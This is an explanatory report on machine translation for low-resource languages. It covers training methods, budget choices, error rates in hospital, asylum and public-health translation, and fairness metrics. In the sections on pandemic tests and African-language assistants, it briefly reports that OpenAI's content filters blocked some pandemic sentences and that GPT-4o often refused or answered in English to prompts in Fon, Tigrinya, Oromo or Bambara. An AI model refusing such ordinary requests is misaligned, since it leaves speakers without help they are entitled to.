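The model with 1 billion parameters slightly beat LLaMA 3, a general model 70 times its size. It didn't beat NLLB-200, and LLaMA 3 is a weak baseline because it officially supports only eight languages. On BOUQuET, the Omnilingual model with 8 billion parameters and the LLaMA model with 70 billion scored almost the same when translating from high-resource languages into English (65.1 and 65.0). From low-resource languages, Omnilingual scored 38.7 and LLaMA scored 33.3. Omnilingual's advantage appeared in languages where LLaMA had seen little text, so a lack of text was probably a larger part of the problem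 than a lack of parameters.

The later stages, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, added much less. Together they raised xCOMET on FLORES+ from 0.735 to 0.747 into English and from 0.523 to 0.541 out of English. This recipe needs far more computing power than a language community or a ministry can usually afford, but either could adapt a model someone else has trained this way.

### Small sets of human translations

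When a language has almost no text, a few thousand well-chosen sentences can be worth commissioning. For *SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), Google tried to cover as many common English words as possible with as few sentences as possible. Software repeatedly picked the sentence with the highest share of common words not yet covered. In a trial on existing translations, this method scored 31.7 on chrF, compared with 30.5 for random sentences. But on the open web it tended to pick nonsense strings packed with nouns, verbs and other content words, so the researchers checked each choice by hand and could edit it. The final 863 sentences cover 5,519 words.

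Fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash on these sentences raised chrF for translation out of English by 2.7 points on average over 80 languages. Adding short documents and a word list to the training data increased the gain to 3.8 points. When the researchers also trained the model to translate into English, it got worse at everything. The training data repeated the same English sentences in each of 115 language pairs, so the model memorised them. Aharoni and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2019 with TED talks.

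MeDLEy, the equivalent set from the Omnilingual project, is designed to cover grammar instead of vocabulary. Linguists wrote 605 paragraphs in five languages around 61 grammatical functions, such as marking a location or showing respect. Translators then translated the paragraphs into 109 low-resource languages, working from whichever of eight major languages suited them, including Swahili and Hindi. In a comparison with the same number of tokens from each dataset, MeDLEy did better than SMOL for translation into English and about as well for translation out of English.

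How much such a set helps depends on what the model has already learned. Alastruey and colleagues fine-tuned two models on MeDLEy and SMOL combined, for five African languages including Wolof and Yoruba. When translating from English, LLaMA 3 improved from 10.1 to 26.8 chrF++ on FLORES+, while NLLB-200, which already covered these languages, improved from 29.0 to 31.6. Even without the new data, NLLB-200 scored higher than LLaMA 3 did with it, so it makes sense to choose the base model before paying translators.

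### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a small model on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Song, Li and colleagues tested small models on 200 languages, then trained them on strong teachers' translations of mostly monolingual text. Models with 2 to 3 billion parameters often matched or surpassed systems with up to 70 billion. Distillation is the right remedy when a good translator exists but is too expensive or can't run offline.

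Khamis had a leading language model produce 7,995 English–Tatar pairs. Fine-tuning on them gave a chrF++ of 32.0, compared with 24.4 for 1,193 pairs from Tatoeba, a volunteer-written collection. The machine-made set was almost seven times as large, so the comparison doesn't show that its sentences were better than the volunteers'.

A teacher model must already be proficient in the language it generates. *TopXGen* (2025) describes a method in which a large model writes text on many topics in a low-resource language and then back-translates it, and lists this requirement as a limitation. Bathla's self-distillation experiment is an extreme example of what happens when the teacher is not proficient. An evaluator should therefore ask speakers to rate a sample of the teacher's output before anyone trains on it.

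### Examples, dictionaries and grammars in the prompt

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. For each input sentence, software searches a collection of translations for the most similar examples and adds them to the prompt. Alastruey and colleagues compared retrieval with fine-tuning on 20 of the languages their model handled worst, using the same data for both. They scored the translations with chrF++ on BOUQuET.

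| System | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual MT, 8 billion parameters | 24.1 | 29.9 |
| + retrieval | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| + fine-tuning | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| + both | 29.3 | 36.7 |
| Original LLaMA 3, 8 billion, + both | 20.1 | 27.9 |

Retrieval helped most with translation into English, because the model already writes English well and can get the meanings of the foreign words from the examples. Fine-tuning helped most with translation out of English, where the model needs practice in writing the target language. It may have failed to help with translation into English because of repeated English sentences, as before. The last row shows that even together, the two methods did not make up for a lack of continued pretraining. The original LLaMA with both still did worse than the Omnilingual model with neither.

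Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages*, relied on retrieval alone in the 2026 WMT competition. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 129 example translations per prompt for 11 language tracks. Their system scored best in the competition for translation from English into Karbi, a language of Assam, but its scores were still low, with a chrF++ of 33.9 and a BLEU of 5.7.

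Scores on held-out data had been much higher. Kokborok into English scored 86.3 on sentences set aside from the training files and 41.6 in the competition, probably because the files contained similar sentences and retrieval found near-copies of the answer. Tests of retrieval therefore need sentences from a different source.

Similar subject matter was more important than the amount of data. Dhawan and colleagues made about 29,000 synthetic pairs from image captions for each of three languages but left them out, because the competition used sports news and government proceedings. Setiawan, Merx and Lau measured the effect of such a mismatch for Dhao, an Indonesian language with no digital text beyond the New Testament. A system fine-tuned on the New Testament scored 36.2 on similar text and 27.1 on the Old Testament. When a language model revised the output using retrieved examples, the Old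 Testament score rose to 35.2. The improvement depended mainly on the number of examples, not on the search method.

Dictionaries and grammars are the last resort. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) shows a typical prompt for Kalamang, which gives the closest dictionary entry for a word, with its part of speech, then a translated sentence with similar words and a passage from a grammar book, and asks the model to reason step by step. Carraro and colleagues note that grammar books in the prompt help mainly when translating from the small language.

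Developers can also generate training sentences from a grammar book, but the results are erratic. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) tested this on translation from Tuatschin, a Romansh variety of Switzerland, into English. The BLEU score was 15.3 without generated sentences and 20.1 with 15,000 sentences built from rules about adverbs. With rules about adjectives and numerals, it was 0.5 with 5,000 sentences, 19.3 with 15,000 and 7.2 with 20,000, so testing only one amount could have made these sentences look either helpful or harmful.

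### Spending 6,000 dollars

Suppose a public body has $6,000 to improve translation from English into one language. The prices below are assumptions, but the computing time is based on *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), in which NVIDIA reports 0.335 processor-hours per million English tokens translated. The table triples that figure to allow for quality checks.

| Use of the money | Assumptions | Result |
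|---|---|---|
| Translators | $0.12 per word, 15.5 words per sentence | 3,200 new sentence pairs |
| Sorting existing pairs by hand | $20 per hour, 200 pairs per hour | 60,000 pairs checked |
| Computing for synthetic data | $3 per processor-hour | 2 billion tokens translated |

Measured in text alone, computing wins easily, but the diagnosis can reverse the order.

A language like Fon has 35,000 religious sentence pairs and 40,000 monolingual sentences. Back-translating all the monolingual text costs about $9, at 75 tokens per sentence, and then there is nothing left to translate. If an audit finds that 30% of the pairs are bad, sorting all the pairs would cost $3,500, which is poor value because software can remove untranslated copies for almost nothing and mismatched pairs do limited harm. Most of the money should therefore go to translators. Adding 3,200 pairs would enlarge the corpus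 by only about 9%, which would help little by itself, so the new pairs should be the kind of text the corpus lacks, such as clinic leaflets. When Carraro and colleagues added 3,408 pairs to their Nheengatu corpus, including transcribed conversation, chrF++ rose by 24 to 27 points on speech but hardly changed on written text.

For a language like Javanese, which has a million web pairs in CCAligned but only 5% of them correct, the problem is quality. Having a speaker sort the pairs costs $0.10 each, so at 5% each good pair costs $2, about the same as the $1.86 for a newly translated sentence. Sorting is cheaper if more than 5.4% of the pairs are good. But a speaker could label just 2,000 pairs for $200, which is enough to test whether an automatic filter works in this language. If the filter keeps half of the 50,000 good pairs, as the language identifier did for Lingala and Oromo, the result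 is 25,000 good pairs, far more than translators could supply for the whole sum.

Burmese has about 850 million words of web text. If Burmese speakers judge that a strong model translates it well, computing is the best use of the money. At three tokens per word, the budget would cover about three quarters of the text. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, also found synthetic data better value at small budgets. It did well for $200 to $400, while human data needed about a hundred times as much money to match it on one task and never matched it on another. However, they studied examples of preferred answers for general language models, not translations, and their result provides no evidence about languages that the generating model can't write.

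A cheap experiment can check the diagnosis before the main spending. Carraro and colleagues needed about 1.3 processor-hours to train their smaller model once. At the assumed price, training three times on half of a corpus and three times on all of it would cost about $25. If the full corpus gives clearly better results, more text of the same kind should help. For Nheengatu legal text, neither longer training nor a larger model raised the score much beyond 29 chrF++. The researchers traced part of the problem to legal terms without a settled translation. Using a glossary in training and in the input raised the share of terms translated correctly from 51.5% to 66.2%. Forcing the system to use the listed terms also helped, but made repetitive output three to five times as common.

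## Deciding whether a system serves a language's speakers fairly

A remedy can raise a language's score and still leave the system unfit for medical or legal text. Whether a system is good enough depends on how people use its translations and what they would have without it. Researchers have measured the consequences of translation errors best in hospitals.

### Errors in hospital instructions

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translators with Microsoft's dedicated translation system on 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families going home. Each set was translated into four languages both ways. Other professional translators scored the text in 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words, without knowing whether a person or the system had translated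 each one. An error counted as "clinically impactful" if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections with such an error, machine | Sections, professional | Whole sets with such an error, machine | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

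One mistranslated instruction for parents was to check the position of the "test tube" instead of the feeding tube. Another mistranslation had "changes in poetry" as a possible effect of surgery instead of changes in sensation. Families take home the whole set of instructions, so the figures for whole sets matter more to them than those for single sections. More than half of the Chinese sets had a serious error even when a professional had translated them.

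Different people scored each language, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. The hospital also tried to adapt the system with its own translated leaflets (1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese), but only the Vietnamese output improved. It couldn't adapt the Somali system because the vendor had not enabled that option.

Language models may do better, but the tests are small. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had professional translators check four sets of instructions translated into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. They found potentially harmful errors in the output of Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot but none in that of ChatGPT-4. With only 12 translations from ChatGPT-4, that could happen by chance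 even if one in five of its translations were harmful.

Error rates also depend on whether evaluators count sentences or whole sections. The review *Beyond translation* cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of Chinese sentences right, while in Seattle 52% of Chinese sections had a serious error. If 90% of sentences are right and a section has four sentences, about a third of sections contain a mistake. The rest of the difference may come from the texts or the systems. For Russian, the study cited in the review found about 89% of sentences correct with GPT-4 and 80% with Google Translate.

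An older test shows a similar spread. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers to explain 20 translated instructions back in English. The translations kept the meaning in 94% of cases for Spanish, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian, although only two people judged each of the last two languages. One Armenian translation told patients to take an "anti-tank missile" instead of ibuprofen for pain. The researchers' first Farsi worksheet was illegible because it ran from left to right, a problem that no translation score would have caught.

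Voice translation can also fail at an earlier step, when software turns speech into text. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) tested all seven sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. On one test set, their errors amounted to between 90% and 297% of the number of words spoken (the rate can exceed 100% because the software also adds words). None of the seven wrote more than 0.8% of utterances in Pashto script, while three other recognisers did so for more than 93%. Whether voice translation works for a Pashto speaker can therefore depend on which recogniser it uses.

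### Asylum cases

The evidence on machine translation in asylum claims consists mainly of individual cases and estimates. Officials compare an applicant's statements, so a small mistranslation can look like a contradiction. In a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, an automatic tool changed "I" to "we" throughout the statement of a woman from Afghanistan. In a PBS interview, a journalist said tools also handled military ranks in Pashto and Dari poorly.

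The most quoted figure comes from The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023), in which a translator estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. He worked with Respond Crisis Translation, a collective that supplies human translators. Applicants probably turn to it more often when something has gone wrong, so his estimate is weak evidence about Afghan cases in general.

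Human interpreters also create inconsistencies. Shehadeh (2026) describes interpreters who work under time pressure and without preparation, and choose the nearest available word when a term has no equivalent. In one case, a lawyer found the Arabic word *bab* translated as "gate" instead of "door", a mistake that prolonged the proceedings. To find out whether machines make asylum decisions less fair, researchers would have to compare human and machine translations of the same statements, as the Seattle team did for hospital instructions.

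### Public-health information in 36 languages

During a pandemic, health agencies need to write to the public and understand what people write back. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested systems from Google (including Gemini), Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on about 2,100 pandemic-related sentences in each of 36 languages. They called a translation usable if the system scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++.

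| Group | Usable from English | Usable into English |
|---|---|---|
| 9 widely used languages, such as French and Swahili | all | all |
| 8 large Asian languages, such as Bengali and Tamil | Malay, Burmese, Tagalog | all |
| 19 languages that aid organisations gave priority, such as Hausa and Somali | Khmer, Lingala | about half |

Public warnings depend most on translation into a language, which is weaker than translation out of it. Of the African languages tested, only Swahili, Lingala and Arabic were usable in both directions. This matters for health warnings in Africa, where epidemics made up 32% of natural disasters between 1995 and 2022, compared with 6% in Asia.

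The "from English" column is less reliable than the other because it applies the same thresholds to different target languages, whose scores aren't comparable. The researchers scored Khmer and Burmese by characters, which they acknowledge tends to inflate scores, so these two languages may be in the table because of the scoring method. Lingala is there only because of Microsoft's system, whose chrF++ score was 19 points above the next best. A lead that large might mean the system had seen the test sentences in training. The researchers' small human check of the thresholds covered only translation into English.

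Some failures don't depend on thresholds. When asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini produced Sorani, another variety of Kurdish that normally uses a different script. OpenAI's content filters blocked some of the pandemic sentences. Quality also changed without warning. Google's chrF++ from Somali into English was 57.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026, so an agency that approved the system in 2023 could have been using a much worse one in 2025.

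### Access to AI assistants

People also use AI systems to ask questions, study and write. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sorts African languages into four categories based on the amount of web text, translation scores, number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy.

| Category | Languages | Examples |
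|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Kinyarwanda |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Twi, Tswana |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Fon, Lingala, Tigrinya |
| Foundational support needed | all others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

"Ready" here means ready to be included in AI safety tests, which check whether a model gives harmful or biased answers. It doesn't mean that a model works well in the language. Bansal and colleagues found no usable translation system in either direction for Kinyarwanda, which is rated "fully ready", while Lingala, rated only "emerging", was one of the few languages they found usable. The number of speakers and a government policy can raise a language's category even if models answer no better in that language.

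Across seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and translation, GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in 14 African languages. Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download, averaged 79.5 in English and 52.6 in the African languages. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have probably narrowed the gap. GPT-4o often answered in English or refused when the prompt was in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara. Speakers of languages that need more tokens also pay more for the same answer.

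Poor translation can also hide safety problems. Azime and colleagues point out that developers often build safety tests for a language by machine-translating English ones. If the translation is bad, the tests may miss harmful answers that speakers of the language would get.

### Turning scores into a judgement

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a formula that combines scores for many languages. The utility *u* of a system in language *l* is its score divided by the best possible score. The weight *d* of the language depends on its number of speakers *n* and on a number τ (tau) between 0 and 1:

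u_l = score_l / best possible score

d_l = n_l^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

M = sum of d_l · u_l over all languages

If τ is 1, a language's weight is proportional to its number of speakers. If τ is 0, every language has the same weight.

Suppose a system scores 90, 85 and 40 out of 100 in languages with 500, 80 and 20 million speakers. Its average score is (500 · 90 + 80 · 85 + 20 · 40) / 600 = 87.7 if weighted by number of speakers, and (90 + 85 + 40) / 3 = 71.7 if every language counts equally.

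| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-weighted average (τ = 1) | 87.7 | How good is translation for a speaker picked at random? |
| Compromise (τ = 0.5) | 82.5 | How good is it if big languages count for more, but less than in proportion to their speakers? |
| Plain average (τ = 0) | 71.7 | How good is it for a language picked at random? |
| Worst case | 40 | How good is it for the worst-served language? |

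The choice of figure affects which languages get funding. Ten more points for the smallest language would raise the speaker-weighted average by 0.3, the plain average by 3.3 and the worst case by 10. Ten more points for the largest would raise the speaker-weighted average by 8.3 and leave the worst case at 40. In real data, Blasi and colleagues found that weighting by speakers gave priority to Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, an intermediate weighting to languages such as Amharic, Bambara and Yoruba, and equal weights to very small languages such as Warlpiri.

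A company that wants to help as many people as possible per dollar has a case for using the speaker-weighted average. A public body that owes a service to every resident should look first at the worst-served language, since good translation for 500 million people doesn't help the 20 million without it. It should also report how many people fall below a usable level, which in the example is 20 million if the threshold is 70. A hospital can weight each language by how many of its own patients need translation instead of by the number of speakers worldwide.

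When nobody knows the best possible score, Blasi and colleagues divide by the highest score observed in any language, so the result can rise when a system gets worse. In the example, the speaker-weighted figure would be 87.7 / 90 = 0.974. If the score for the largest language, with 500 million speakers, fell from 90 to 85, the figure would rise to 0.982 even though no other language's system had improved. The denominator should therefore stay fixed over time. For translation they used a fixed value, a BLEU score of 70, but that doesn't make BLEU comparable across target languages. Human ratings on a common scale would be a better input.

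A single score per language can also hide that a system serves some speakers less well than others. In the same paper's test of question answering, utility was about 10% lower for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

### Is a rough translation better than none?

Supporters of machine translation compare it with the language assistance people get now. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. *Beyond translation* cites evidence that any language assistance improves comprehension, and that imperfect machine output often reassures patients but worries clinicians. Bansal and colleagues argue that aid workers in a crisis must use any usable system, whoever provides it.

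Opponents point to errors that readers can't see. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* says that unsupervised machine translation is "wreaking havoc" in asylum and health care, and that officials reject applications over inconsistencies the software created. The organisation provides an alternative to machine translation, so it has an interest in the question as well as direct experience. Research on users supports part of its concern. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites evidence that clumsy wording lowers people's trust more than wrong meaning does, and that readers use fluency to judge overall quality. As systems become more fluent, their remaining errors should therefore become harder to notice.

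Both sides can be right about different uses. A patient who receives a clumsy but mostly correct leaflet, with the English text attached and a number to call, is probably better off than one who receives only the English. That is much less likely if nine in ten sections contain a serious error, as in Somali, or if the reader can't ask anyone. None of these hospital studies followed patients home to see whether those given machine translations did better than those given no translation. That comparison would be the most useful experiment to run, though a hospital could not ethically withhold an available interpreter for it.

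### Coverage and control

Many speakers want better coverage. Most people who answered Azime and colleagues' questionnaire in several African countries had trouble finding material online in their languages, and many doubted the quality of Google Translate. Others care as much about who owns the system. Surangika Ranathunga, a researcher from Sri Lanka, objects in Massey University's *AI speaks English* that people's data goes to overseas systems they don't control, and she wants countries to build and host their own. Azime and colleagues also want communities to take charge of collecting text in their languages.

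An agency that keeps control of its private messages may get worse translations, at least in some languages. Moerman et al. (2026), in *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context*, compared systems in 14 languages, giving the systems similar, previously translated sentences as examples. A dedicated translation system was better overall, but Gemini Pro beat it in six languages. Using the best system for each language might therefore mean sending those messages to an outside company.

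A community may also not want outsiders to collect texts in its language, for example because the texts are sacred or because elders recorded them only for their families. In a fairness average, a language without a system scores zero whether developers neglected it or its speakers refused, so an evaluator should list refusals separately.

### Promises and results

Blasi and colleagues found that the approximate economic output of a language's users predicted the number of research papers about the language better than the number of users did. Public programmes could correct this, but much of what governments have produced so far is policy documents. Azime and colleagues report that 12 of Africa's 54 countries have a national AI policy and that Kenya and Morocco are writing theirs. Most of the people they surveyed didn't know about their country's AI strategy or spending.

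Sri Lanka's government is considering building its own translation systems. It could start from Ranathunga's collection of more than 100,000 Sinhala–Tamil–English sentences, which took three years to build and began with a grant from Google. In July 2026 the team was still preparing to release the collection.

Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026) show in *AfriScience-MT* why such projects can deliver less than planned. They planned to have whole scientific papers translated into six African languages, including Hausa, Luganda and isiZulu. Translators reported needing up to ten times as long as for ordinary text, partly because many scientific terms had no established translation. The team switched to short summaries and produced 7,605 sentences in each language, along with glossaries of 130 to 587 terms. A budget based on ordinary translation rates would be too small for work like this.

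Companies have added languages faster than they have improved translation quality. In 2020, more than half of the languages in the pandemic test had no commercial translation system. By 2025, at least one company supported each of the 36 languages tested, but most of the priority languages still lacked a usable system for translation from English. Companies also limit how their systems may be used. In *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation*, Moody quotes a 2023 OpenAI policy that prohibited "high risk government decision-making", including on migration and asylum. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to translate a client's statement isn't making a government decision, so a rule worded like this may not cover the most common danger.

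### A decision procedure by use

An evaluator can start from the harm that an undetected error would do. The table gives suggested minimum standards, not legal ones.

| Use | Evidence to demand | Human translator | What to tell users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the gist of a website or news article | Speakers find that most of 50 passages keep their main meaning | Not needed | That software translated the page, with a link to the original |
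| Directions, bookings, simple questions at a desk | The same, plus a test of speech recognition with local speakers | On request | That they can ask for an interpreter |
| Public leaflets and warnings | Speakers mark errors in at least 100 passages of the same kind, in the direction needed | Corrects the text before publication | Who checked it and when, and where to ask questions |
| Medicines and discharge instructions | Blind comparison with professional translations, by whole document | Reviews every text | That software wrote the draft, with the original attached and an interpreter's number |
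| Consent, asylum statements, legal rights | No test score is enough | Translates from the start | That they have a human translator and can correct the record |

According to Martos and colleagues, Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits machine translation of medical documents without human review when accuracy is essential, when the text is technical, or when a patient's rights or benefits depend on it. Review takes too long for urgent warnings, but an agency can have people translate standard messages in advance, leaving only dates and places to fill in.

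Evidence that a system serves a language's speakers fairly must come from the same language, direction and kind of text as the intended use. A good benchmark score isn't enough, since the benchmark's own translations may be wrong. For *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), annotators rechecked a sample of translations from the FLORES+ benchmark. In Jinghpaw, spoken mainly in Myanmar, they judged only one sentence correct and found 13 critical errors.

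Checking for rare but serious errors takes a larger sample than measuring average quality. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passages contain such an error, speakers need to check about 300 passages and find none. Someone should repeat a smaller test every few months, because providers change their systems without asking their users.

If a hospital has no written translation it can trust, Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English instructions and having an interpreter explain them aloud. The patient then repeats the instructions in their own words while the interpreter is still on the line. This works for any language that has an interpreter, however badly software translates it. A human translator should translate any notice that accompanies a machine translation, because the same software may garble the warning.
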